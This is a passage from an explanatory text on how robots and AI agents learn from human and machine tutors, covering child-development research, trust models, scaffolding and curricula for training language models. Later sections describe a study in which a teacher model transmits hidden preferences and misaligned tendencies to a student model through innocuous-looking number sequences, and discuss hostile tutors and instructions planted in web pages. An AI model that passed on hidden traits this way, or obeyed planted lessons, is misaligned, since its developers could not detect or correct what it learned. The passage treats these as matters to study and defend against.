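The main drawback of modelling a person's beliefs as well as their goals is that the possibilities multiply. Suppose the woman might want any of 35 block arrangements. If three blocks could each be in either drawer, she might also have any of eight beliefs about where they are, so the robot has to consider 280 combinations instead of 35. The robot can also misread her, as a pragmatic learner may misread a person who isn't teaching.

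### What toddlers understand about beliefs

By about age four, children can usually say that someone with an outdated belief will look in the wrong place. Younger children struggle with such questions, so researchers watch their eyes instead. *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) reported that 25-month-olds looked to where a person with a false belief was about to act. This suggested that children understand false beliefs long before they can talk about them.

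Other researchers could not repeat the result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate it with 48 two- and three-year-olds, and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original videos, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the correct place even in scenes where they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. If toddlers don't anticipate the action, their gaze can't show whether they would account for a false belief.

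Other methods have given mixed results. Woo (2022, *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*) showed toddlers two characters who each opened a box for someone who wanted a toy. If the toy had moved without the characters seeing it, the toddlers preferred the one who opened its original box, and so had apparently meant to help. But Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found no sign that 18-month-olds expected a person with a false belief to act in any particular way. They suggested that children of this age may notice whether someone knows a fact without representing what the person wrongly believes.

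ManyBabies 2, a project involving 47 laboratories, tested this simpler ability in 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*). Participants watched cartoons in which one character chased another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In the main test, the character being chased hid in one box and then moved to the other. The chaser either watched all of this or went away and came back after the move. The chaser then entered the tunnel, and the researchers recorded which exit participants looked at during the four seconds before it came out.

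Viewers who consider what the chaser knows should look more at the correct exit when the chaser has seen everything than when it has missed the move. The adults did this. The toddlers tended to look at the correct exit in both cases but, contrary to the prediction, did so more when the chaser had not seen the move. The looking-time data were about 21 times as likely if the chaser's knowledge made a difference as if it made none. The toddlers' first looks were inconclusive.

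*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) suggests that differences in timing between the two versions, or the effort of following the story, may explain the odd result. The toddlers may also have been losing interest, since their anticipation weakened over the four introductory scenes while the adults' grew stronger. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long look can mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that testing more babies doesn't reveal which.

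ManyBabies 2 did not test false beliefs, so it doesn't directly refute the 2007 claim. But if toddlers can't tell a knowing character from an ignorant one, they are unlikely to understand false beliefs. Some of this understanding may appear first in language. In another of Zimmer's studies, children aged 27 and 36 months heard that one character "knows" where an object is and another "thinks" it is somewhere else. They looked first towards the box chosen by the character who knew, but their preference switched when the narrator asked where the object was.

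The evidence about toddlers is too uncertain to guide a design, but designers don't have to wait for psychologists to settle it. A robot with a camera can record who was in the room when each block moved. This is enough to solve the two-drawer problem, and it takes much less work than fully modelling the woman's mind.

### How children choose whom to believe

The evidence that children learn selectively is much better. In the standard experiment, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. They then disagree about something new, and the child has to decide whom to believe. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three such experiments with 119 preschoolers. Four-year-olds sought and accepted information from the accurate speaker, but three-year-olds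 did not reliably do so. Both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the answer to one who admitted ignorance.

Age also affects how children treat mistakes. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), three-year-olds preferred the more accurate of two speakers only if that speaker had made no mistakes, while four-year-olds compared how often each had been wrong. Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that a preference for the accurate speaker could last a week. Even babies can be influenced by a person's earlier behaviour. Ishikawa and Itakura review a study in which infants were less likely to copy a woman who lit a lamp with her forehead if she had earlier looked delighted by an empty container.

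A track record like a four-year-old's is easy to program. A robot that starts out with no opinion about a tutor can estimate her accuracy as

(times right + 1) / (times right + times wrong + 2)

With no evidence this gives 0.5. A tutor who has been correct four times out of four gets 5/6, and one who has been correct three times out of four gets 4/6. Suppose the first says that the wide block is in the left drawer and the second says it is in the right. The odds of being correct are 5 to 1 for the first tutor and 2 to 1 for the second. If both drawers seemed equally likely beforehand and the tutors judge independently, the odds that the block is in the left drawer are 5 to 2, or about 71%. A robot that followed the three-year-olds' rule would ignore the second tutor after her one mistake, and would have no way to choose between two tutors who had both made mistakes.

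Young children's trust in a speaker can depend on social appeal and confidence as well as accuracy. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six. When one speaker knew more but the other had more appealing social characteristics, three-year-olds did not consistently favour either, while children aged four and over favoured the more knowledgeable speaker. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew nothing about two speakers believed the confident one 59% of the time. This fell to about 41% when they had heard her make mistakes earlier.

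Children also have to consider what a speaker stands to gain. According to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, they start to mistrust opponents in competitive games at around five. A speaker's track record isn't enough on its own, since a knowledgeable opponent may still want the listener to lose.

A lesson can fail because the learner misunderstood the tutor. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* discusses an experiment in which a woman repeatedly misled three-year-olds about which bowl hid a sticker. They kept following her when she pointed at the empty bowl, but were quicker to stop when she put a marker on it. They may have distrusted her more in the second case, or they may have trusted her and decided that the marker meant something else. A robot faces the same question when it follows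 a lesson on building a tower and the tower falls. If it always blames the tutor, it will trust her less because of its own misunderstandings, so it should first check how sure it was of what she meant.

### When watching someone is worth the time

Reliable people aren't always useful to watch, because they may be doing something irrelevant. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, built a model of how people decide whether to watch someone, whom to watch and when to stop. They tested it with a grid game in which the player has to reach a treasure chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. To get past the barrier, the player needs an amulet of the same colour, which only one of several wizards has. The player loses 3 points for each step, 5 for asking a wizard and 1 for standing still to watch another character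 take a step.

At every turn, the model compares the cost of acting now, C_self, with the expected cost of watching character j for a while and then acting:

Q_obs(j) = Σ pᵢ · (c_obs · Tᵢ + C_planᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the character wants and what it believes about the amulet, and pᵢ is its current probability. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch before the character's path revealed the right wizard or ruled out the hypothesis. C_planᵢ is the player's remaining cost after that, and c_obs is the cost of watching one step.

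Suppose there are two wizards. One is 4 steps from the player and the other is 8, and they are 6 steps apart. The chest is 7 steps from the near wizard and 5 from the far one. Asking the near wizard, then the far one, and then walking to the chest costs

4 · 3 + 5 + 6 · 3 + 5 + 5 · 3 = 55

If the player already knew which wizard to ask, the trip would cost 38 points for the near one or 44 for the far one, an average of 41. Say that another character, who knows where the amulet is, will reveal the right wizard after six steps if it needs the amulet too. Watching and then acting would cost 6 + 41, or 47. But if that character is heading for a chest with no barrier, the player might watch for four steps, learn nothing about the wizards, and still face the full 55, for a total of 59. With p as the probability that the character needs the amulet, watching is worthwhile if

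47p + 59(1 − p) < 55

which means that p must be above one-third.

The player then watches one step and recalculates. A step towards the wizards makes it more likely that the character needs the amulet. The update uses Bayes' rule and the formula for noisy-rational choice, except that the character now prefers low-cost actions instead of high-value ones. The character's beliefs and goals are both unknown, so the model infers them together. If several characters are available, the player watches the one with the lowest expected cost, and stops watching once the expected cost of acting is no higher than that of watching.

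The published formula for C_self includes the cost of asking every remaining wizard, although a player who found the amulet at the first would stop there. In the example, a player who stops on finding the amulet has a cost of 38 half the time and 55 the other half, or 46.5 on average. That is slightly less than the cost of watching, 47, so watching would not be worthwhile even if the other character certainly needed the amulet. A designer who borrows the method should use this average.

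### Four experiments with wizards

Ying and colleagues recruited 321 adults online for four experiments and kept 298 in the analysis. The first experiment had one chest and one expert, a character who knew which wizard had the amulet. The second had three chests, so players also had to work out where the expert was going. The third added another expert, and the fourth replaced one expert with a novice, who had to try wizards until it found the right one.

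The researchers set all the model's parameters in advance and compared the full model with three reduced versions. The table shows the correlation between the number of steps each version watched and the number people watched. The last two experiments each have two correlations because there were two characters to watch.

| Version of the model | One expert, one chest | One expert, three chests | Two experts | Expert / novice |
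|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Doesn't infer goals or beliefs | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| Doesn't compare costs | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Does neither | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.24 / −0.41 |

Correlation can be high even if a model always predicts twice as much watching as actually occurred. The researchers therefore also measured concordance, which reaches 1 only if the predictions match the actual numbers. With the data from all four experiments pooled, the full model scored 0.89 and no other model scored above 0.21.

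Without the cost comparison, the model kept watching as long as there was something left to learn, even when the player was next to the wizards and could have asked. Without inferences about goals and beliefs, it decided only once, at the start, whether to watch until the character reached its first wizard. It couldn't stop early when the character's direction had already revealed the answer or when the character turned out to be heading somewhere irrelevant.

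People preferred to watch the novice in one layout with few wizards, where it stood close to one of them. If it spoke to that wizard and then set off for its chest, it must have found the amulet. In a layout with many wizards, seeing the novice try one ruled out very little, so people preferred to watch the expert. A robot that always watched the most knowledgeable person would choose the wrong person in the first layout. If the woman is reading while her son tries lids on a jar, the robot will learn more about lids from him.

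The model still leaves a lot out. People watched more than it predicted, and often watched the character it ignored. It starts each game afresh, so it keeps no record of who tends to be helpful. The characters were also pursuing their own goals, not teaching. All four versions of the model predicted the total cost of people's games well, so the experiments show that the full model explains when people watch, but not that a robot using it would finish at a much lower total cost. The researchers could also list every combination of goal and belief in the game and calculate the probabilities beforehand, which nobody could do for a real kitchen.

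### Combining advice with experience

A sentence of advice can save a learner a lot of time spent watching. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) studied how people and a computer model combine advice with what they find out for themselves. They used ten video games in which every object is a coloured square and players have to discover the rules. Some of the 120 players learned alone, and others first read advice written by a previous player, either a person or the model.

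The model considers possible sets of rules T, and judges them by its own experience E and by the advice L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

To estimate P(E | T), the learner runs the game under the supposed rules T and checks how often they produce the evidence E it has seen. For P(L | T), it uses a language model to estimate how likely someone who believed those rules would be to write the advice L. This is a simple form of theory of mind, because the learner treats a message as evidence of what the writer believes about the game. P(T) is higher for simpler rules.

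Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. In four of the games, players who had read a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions. People learned about as well from the model's advice as from other people's, but the model learned better from model-written advice than from human advice. It had trouble using human advice like "orange is like terminator".

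About 11% of the human messages contained a mistake. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. Other players touched green about five times in the first three rounds and found it harmless, but the person and the model that received the warning both avoided green in those rounds, so they could not discover the mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows how a learner could get out of this. Suppose the learner starts with a belief of 0.5 that green is deadly. A well-informed adviser would write "avoid green" with probability 0.2 if green is deadly and 0.02 if it isn't, so the warning raises the learner's belief to 0.91. Now suppose that only half of advisers are well informed, and that the rest write "avoid green" with probability 0.1 whether or not green is deadly. The warning then has a probability of 0.15 if green is deadly and 0.06 if it isn't, so the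 belief rises only to 0.71. If the learner touches green and survives, the probability that the adviser was well informed drops from 0.5 to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.1), or 0.17, and her next warning will count for less.

Colas and colleagues' model can't yet judge whether advice is reliable, which they name as a next step. Whether to test a warning also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Losing an extra life in a video game does little harm, but a robot told that a pan is hot should not touch it to check whether the tutor is reliable.

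### Language models as judges of people

Language models are trained on many descriptions of false-belief tests, so a correct answer may come from memory. To avoid this, Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program, presented in 2025, that searches for new stories that models get wrong. In these stories, people move things, leave rooms and tell each other secrets. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly on one set. The program had picked those stories for their difficulty, and GPT-4o is now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from the score. Still, newly generated stories are a better test than familiar ones, and a designer can base them on situations the agent will meet.

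A learner also needs to notice when a speaker has something to gain. In 2025, Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues used experiments borrowed from psychology to test whether language models do this. The models discounted advice from biased sources much as people do, and roughly as much as a rational calculation recommends. With real sponsored advertisements, their judgements followed the calculation much less closely, partly because other details were distracting. Prompting the models to think about the speaker's intentions and incentives helped considerably. Before an agent saves anything from a web page, it should probably have to work out, as a separate step, who wrote the page and what they want.

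### When the tutor is another model

Stronger models that write training examples for weaker ones are tutors too. They are cheap to use, and developers can test them before the lessons begin. An experiment that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 shows that it isn't enough to check that the lessons themselves are harmless.

Researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted sequence and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A model that had learned to misbehave also passed on some of its harmful tendencies through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

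The effect appeared when teacher and student had started from the same model, and generally not when they came from different model families. A toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows why. Suppose its answers about number sequences depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. Teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Raising the teacher's a to 1 gives it a preference for owls and also changes its sequence answers from 0 to 1. The student is then trained to match those answers. Ordinary training adjusts a and b equally, so both end up at 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls from data that never mentions them. In a model with a different structure, the adjustments that match the sequence answers may not affect its preference for owls.

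Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those places out of the training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. So a student doesn't inevitably inherit its teacher's traits, but nobody can rule out that it has by reading the lessons. Developers can record which model wrote each piece of training text, choose a teacher from another model family if they have doubts about the teacher, and test the student for traits that the lessons never mentioned.

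### Tutors who are wrong or hostile

Anyone who can teach an agent can also teach it something harmful. Most bad lessons will probably be honest mistakes or jokes, but some tutors will mislead the agent for their own gain, and a few will want to cause damage. A bad lesson can spoil every later task that relies on it, and an agent that shares what it learns will spread it to others.

The robot could accept lessons only from people it recognises. This would exclude strangers, but not somebody using the owner's account or imitating her voice, and it wouldn't protect the robot from the owner's mistakes. The robot would also reject good advice, since a visiting cook may know more about the oven than anyone in the household.

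An agent can settle conflicts between its tutors by ranking them. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for instance, put the company's instructions above those of the developer who builds a product, and the developer's above the user's. Instructions that the model finds in a web page or document have no authority. But rank is a poor guide to who knows the facts. The woman may be entitled to decide what the robot builds, while only her son knows which drawer the block is in. The robot should therefore keep a tutor's right to set goals separate from its estimate of how often she is correct.

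Track records help with the second question, and they work best against honest mistakes. A newcomer has no track record, and a patient deceiver can earn a good one. By the formula above, a tutor who has been right 98 times out of 98 has an estimated accuracy of 0.99. If a mistaken lesson about folding napkins would do 1 point of damage, the expected loss from believing her is 0.01, and the robot should fold the napkins as taught. If a mistaken lesson about a safety catch would do 1,000 points of damage, the expected loss is 10. Asking a second person is then worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 10 points and the second person would reliably catch the mistake. This calculation underestimates the risk from a deceiver, who will save the one false lesson for the moment when it does the most harm.

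A limit on what lessons can change works even when the agent misjudges the tutor. Any guest might be allowed to teach the robot a new way to stack plates, but no lesson given in the kitchen, even by the owner, could switch off the force limit on its arm. The robot will sometimes refuse a sensible exception as a result, and somebody has to decide in advance which settings to protect. Such limits seem the best place to start for an agent that may meet a hostile tutor. Within them, the agent can use recognition, rank and track records to decide how to treat a lesson. The robot should also store each lesson with the name of the person who gave it, so that the owner can find and delete everything that came from a bad source. This is much harder once training has mixed the lessons into the model's weights, so the robot should keep new lessons as notes until someone has checked them.

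## Setting the difficulty and the amount of help

Even a tutor whom the robot understands and trusts can waste its time by setting tasks that are too hard or too easy. A robot that can barely stack two blocks will learn as little from an afternoon of failing to build towers of five as from an afternoon of building towers of two.

In his 2002 talk *The Why?*, the psychologist David Wood, who spent decades studying tutoring, separated three decisions that tutors make: how much help to give, what to work on next, and when to step in. The best-known studies of children concern the first decision, and the rule they made famous failed a large test in 2025. Engineers have made more progress on the second. Wood admitted he had no general answer to the third.

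### Thirty children and a wooden pyramid

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) described how one tutor taught 30 children aged three, four and five to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The blocks fitted together with pegs and holes, in five layers of four with a single block on top. The tutor let the children work out as much as they could for themselves. She helped with words first, and used her hands only if words weren't enough.

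Each layer takes three joins, two to make pairs of blocks and one to put the pairs together, so the whole pyramid takes 15. According to Coggle's *child psychology topic 4*, an unsigned set of student notes on the study, the five-year-olds made more than 75% of the joins without help, the four-year-olds 50% and the three-year-olds 10%. The three-year-olds often rejected the tutor's suggestions, especially spoken ones, while the older children almost never did. The notes also give the share of the tutor's help that succeeded:

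| Age | Telling | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 63% |
| 5 | 57% | 80% |

Showing had a higher success rate than telling, by 22 or 23 points at every age. This wasn't an experiment, since the tutor chose when to show and when to tell, and a child who has just watched a step has less left to work out. But she usually showed a step after telling had failed, which makes the higher success rate more impressive. A robot that can't follow "use the wide one" may succeed if its teacher picks up the block and places it.

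The study had one tutor and no comparison group, so it couldn't establish that her methods were better than others. It is famous for the word "scaffolding", meaning temporary help that lets a learner do what it can't yet do alone. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) explains that the tutor takes over the parts of a task that are beyond the child, who can then concentrate on the rest. The help is meant to let the child understand the task, so that it needs less help next time. The child must also be able to recognise a solution before it can produce one. The same is true of a robot, because if it can't tell a finished tower from a heap, help with its grip won't teach it to build a tower.

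The 1976 paper lists six things a tutor does for the child. Three of them simplify the task: limiting the choices, pointing out what matters, and demonstrating a good solution. Wood recalls mothers hiding a block under a hand so that the child would stop fiddling with it and attend to the others. The other three concern motivation: getting the child interested, keeping it working toward the goal, and controlling its frustration.

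### The zone of proximal development

Researchers soon linked scaffolding to an older idea, the zone of proximal development. This was the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's name for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help from an adult or a more able peer. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, notes that Vygotsky described children who did equally well alone but differed in how far they got with help. Vygotsky thought their performance with help was more useful for teaching. Two robots could differ in the same way. Both might stack two blocks unaided, but when the woman points to the right block each time, one might stack four while the other still stops at two.

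The 1976 paper did not mention Vygotsky, although Jerome Bruner, one of its three authors, had written the introduction to the first English translation of Vygotsky's *Thought and Language* in 1962. Stone credits Courtney Cazden with explicitly connecting the two ideas in 1979, and many teachers now treat them as one.

Hardman (2026), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, considers this a serious misreading. In her account, scaffolding helps a child through a single task, while the zone concerns a change in how the child thinks, which can take years. A teacher can scaffold the alphabet with a song, but a child needs three or four years of teaching to read for meaning. Xi and Lantolf (2021), in *Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development*, also call the relationship between the two ideas problematic. Engineers nearly always define the zone narrowly, as the set of tasks that a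 machine can do with help but not yet without it. This definition is usable, but findings based on it don't tell us much about development in Vygotsky's sense.

### More help after a failure, less after a success

Contingent tutoring turns scaffolding into a rule that a program could follow. Wood describes five levels of help:

1. general encouragement, such as "You have a go"
2. a specific suggestion, such as finding the next biggest blocks
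3. a specific suggestion with pointing
4. preparing the next step, so that the child only has to choose between two options or decide whether to act
5. demonstrating the step

If the child fails, the tutor immediately offers more help. If the child succeeds, she offers less the next time.

Suppose a robot completes its next step 20% of the time with help at level 1, 40% at level 2, 60% at level 3, 80% at level 4 and 95% at level 5. A tutor who moves up one level after each failure and down one level after each success will spend nearly two-thirds of her turns at levels 2 and 3, and the robot will succeed about half the time. As the robot improves, she will move down to level 1 without having to decide when it is ready for less help.

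Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*, tested the rule on 32 three-year-olds, in four groups of eight, using a similar block puzzle. One group had a contingent tutor, the second always got demonstrations, and the third got only spoken instruction. In the fourth, the "swing" group, the tutor alternated between the most and the least explicit help regardless of how the child was doing. The children then built the puzzle alone, and those who had the contingent tutor did far better than the others.

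Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, puts the effect at between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations, which is almost too large to believe. If scores follow a bell curve, even the lower figure means that a child from the contingent group would outscore a child from another group about 99 times in 100. Stone also points out that nobody had measured how well the children could build before the lesson.

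Later studies seemed to support the idea. Stone describes one from 1991 in which 20 three-year-olds got contingent help with a jigsaw from an experimenter and nine got help from their mothers. The experimenter's group improved more, but the mothers' help was mostly contingent too, and an experimenter differs from a mother in many other ways. In a 1993 study with 32 older children in each group, those who got contingent help learned faster about a balance scale and remembered more. By 2002, Wood counted about 20 studies and thought they had largely confirmed the idea.

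### The replication

*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct replication of the 1978 experiment, with 285 three-year-olds. The researchers registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned each child to one of the original four kinds of teaching. The lessons took about as long as in 1978, and the tutors followed their instructions about as often (68.9% of the time, compared with 70%). But when the children worked alone afterwards, those who had received contingent help did no better than the others in results, efficiency or independence.

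Hendrick reports that the data strongly supported there being no difference. Three of the four groups performed much like their counterparts in 1978. The contingent group differed because the original eight children had made far more attempts at the puzzle than the new ones did. The original children may simply have been unusually keen. With eight children in a group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of one standard deviation between groups.

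The replication rules out anything like the original effect. If its groups were about equal in size, each had about 71 children, which is enough to detect a benefit of three standard deviations but perhaps not a benefit of a quarter of a standard deviation. The tutors taught all 285 children, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and the result doesn't show that teaching is useless.

It also leaves open whether the rule would help older children. Smit told Hendrick that many of the children lost attention, and that the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones. Wood told Smit that the world young children grow up in has changed a lot, but this is hard to test without a more specific claim. Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* quotes Smit as saying that scaffolding "doesn't work as well as was believed", and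 that timing and dosage need more study.

Tutors in both experiments broke the rule about three times in ten. A computer could follow it every time, though nobody knows whether that would have made a difference to the children. The computer would still have to decide when a pause counts as a failure. Wood found that commercial tutoring programs stepped in after a fixed time or a fixed number of attempts. He and Heather Wood avoided the problem in their own program by giving help only when the learner asked for it.

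Children therefore no longer provide good evidence for the rule. The rule could still suit a machine, but designers have to justify it by how machines learn.

### A tutor that only suggests goals

Choosing what a learner should attempt next is separate from helping with the attempt. In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) built a simulated tutor that only suggests goals. Its pupil, GANGSTR, is an autotelic agent, meaning one that sets its own goals, and it controls a simulated robot arm with five blocks in front of it.

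GANGSTR describes the arrangement of five blocks with 30 yes-or-no values, three for each of the ten pairs: whether the two blocks are close together, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. These values allow about a billion combinations, but most are impossible, such as those in which two blocks are each above the other. About 70,000 are physically reachable, and each is a possible goal. Every attempt starts with all the blocks on the table.

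A frontier goal is an arrangement that the agent has already discovered and that is one block's move away from an arrangement it has never seen. The unseen neighbour is a beyond goal. If the agent has built a tower of three but never one of four, the tower of three is a frontier goal and the tower of four is a beyond goal. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent moves at random until it has come across some easy arrangements.
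2. In an episode with the tutor, the tutor suggests a frontier goal.
3. If the agent achieves it, the tutor suggests a neighbouring beyond goal.
4. If the agent fails at the beyond goal, it stores the pair of goals.
5. In an episode alone, the agent has an even chance of rehearsing a stored pair, in the same order, or practising a goal picked at random from those it has discovered.

The tutor never demonstrates anything, but suggesting the frontier goal is a kind of help. An agent that has just built the suggested tower of three has to place only one more block to complete a tower it has never seen. Without the suggestion, it would have to build that new tower from five scattered blocks.

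GANGSTR can also plan. It keeps a map of the arrangements it has visited and estimates how often it succeeds in getting from one to another. It multiplies these success rates to estimate its chance of completing a route with several steps. A route with three steps at 90% each has a 73% chance, while a shorter one with steps at 90% and 60% has a 54% chance. In tests, the agent takes the route with the highest estimated chance. In training, it sometimes picks one of the five shortest instead, to learn how reliable they are. Without the map, an agent with the same tutor scored over 45% lower.

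### One episode in five hundred

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of episodes that involved the tutor, with five training runs for each setting. They tested the agents on 11 kinds of arrangement, such as towers of different heights or a small pyramid next to a tower of two.

| Episodes with the tutor | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Fails to master the complex arrangements |
| 0.2% | Discovers every kind of arrangement and learns to build them |
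| 20% | Learns them faster, and the tutor has nothing new to suggest after about 30% of training |
| 100% | Does much better than with no tutor, but learns more slowly than with 20% |

Without a tutor, the agent never discovered towers of four or five, because random movements almost never produce them. It found two towers side by side by chance, but couldn't learn to build them reliably until the tutor began to suggest the preceding step. Full-time tutoring was probably slower because it left the agent no episodes to practise what it had already found.

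Rehearsal mattered most when the tutor was rarely there. An agent that didn't store its failed goals struggled when the tutor was present in only 0.2% of episodes. When the tutor was present in 20%, it mastered the arrangements but took longer than an agent that did store them. Storing failed goals lets the agent keep working on a suggestion after the tutor has gone, which is a simple form of what psychologists call internalisation.

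Akakzia and colleagues also tested whether a program for choosing goals could replace the tutor. Such automatic curricula usually favour goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. One version sorted discovered goals into the 11 kinds used in the test and had the agent practise whichever kind it was improving at fastest. This agent did better than one that picked goals at random, but never covered the whole range. The other version favoured goals on which three copies of the agent's value estimate disagreed, and did no better than random choice. Both did worse than the agent whose tutor appeared in 0.2% of episodes.

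Both programs could choose only among goals that the agent had already discovered, so neither could choose a tower of four until the agent had discovered it. The tutor had a complete map of the possible arrangements, so it could name goals the agent had never encountered. The experiment therefore shows how valuable that knowledge is, but not that it has to come from a tutor, because an agent with the same map could have suggested the tower of four to itself.

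A human tutor would not have such a map or the simulated tutor's complete list of the agent's discoveries. The woman with the blocks would have to find out what the robot had built overnight before she could suggest the next step. The 0.2% figure covers only the episodes in which the tutor speaks, not the work of keeping track of the pupil in all the others. The simulated tutor also communicates its goals in the agent's own code, so they are unambiguous.

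GANGSTR always tries what the tutor suggests and never has to weigh a suggestion against a goal of its own. This does no harm with a perfect tutor. But if a careless tutor suggested an arrangement that can't be built, the agent would fail, store the arrangement as a goal and keep returning to it when alone.

### Why language models need mixed results

Difficulty matters in a very direct way when reinforcement learning compares a language model's attempts at the same problem. If a checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0, the comparison is

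advantage of an attempt = r − average r of the group

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 and becomes more likely, while each failure gets −0.125 and becomes less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that n independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

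P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this gives:

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups with mixed results | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,004 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 104 |

A problem that the model solves one time in a hundred therefore takes about 13 times as much computing per useful group as one it solves half the time. Problems it nearly always solves are just as wasteful.

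Developers can discard the useless groups. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped every group with uniform results and kept sampling until it had a full batch of mixed ones. Adding this step raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. But discarding groups doesn't help the model with the problems it never solves, which are often the ones its developers care about most.

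### Hints and partial solutions

Giving the model the beginning of a solution makes a hard problem easier. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 63% of the time, it completes the whole proof about 1% of the time.

| Steps already given | Chance of finishing the proof | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 57% |
| 8 | 40% | 98% |

The developer can begin training by giving the model the first eight steps of a ten-step task. Once the model reliably completes the last two, the developer gives it only the first seven, then six, and so on until it completes all ten itself.

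*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) automates this by revealing the first part of a solution and adjusting its length for each problem according to how well the model has been doing on it. This is very close to the contingent rule that failed to help three-year-olds, but here there is a clear reason for it to work. If the model succeeds about half the time, nearly every group of attempts includes both successes and failures. This kind of training stops when every attempt has the same result, whereas a child can learn from a demonstration without failing at anything.

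A hint can also be a piece of advice. In *Scaf-GRPO* (2025), Xichen Zhang and colleagues let the model work alone at first and give hints only for problems on which it has stopped making progress. The hints start with a general idea and become more concrete, up to steps of the solution, much like Wood's five levels. On one mathematics competition, a model trained this way scored 44% higher, in relative terms, than one trained without hints.

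Adding easier problems can hold back progress on hard ones. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when the two were mixed, as training concentrated on problems the model could already solve. Giving the model the opening of a correct solution to the hard problems worked better, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the opening.

All these methods need somebody to have solved the problem already. When there is no solution, developers can have a model write its own exercises. In *R-Zero*, Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to write questions and another to answer them. The question-writer got the highest reward when the other copy was right about half the time. Since there was no answer key, the program treated the most common answer as correct. As the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were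 actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. By then, the model was training on wrong answers to more than a third of the exercises, even though their difficulty was about right.

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model writes exercises, a second copy trains on them, and the first earns a reward if the second then improves on a set of real, hard problems. The researchers chose problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The exercises still helped, although the copy writing them couldn't solve those problems either. Whether an exercise was clear and well formed mattered more than whether its answer was correct.

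This partly replaces the tutor in *Help Me Explore*. The automatic curricula in that experiment could only pick from goals the agent had already encountered, while a language model can write a problem that nobody has given it. Its training included enough mathematics for it to estimate what lies between an easy problem and a hard one, although it doesn't have a complete picture of the possible problems. A robot arm without such training would have more trouble doing this.

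### Taking the help away

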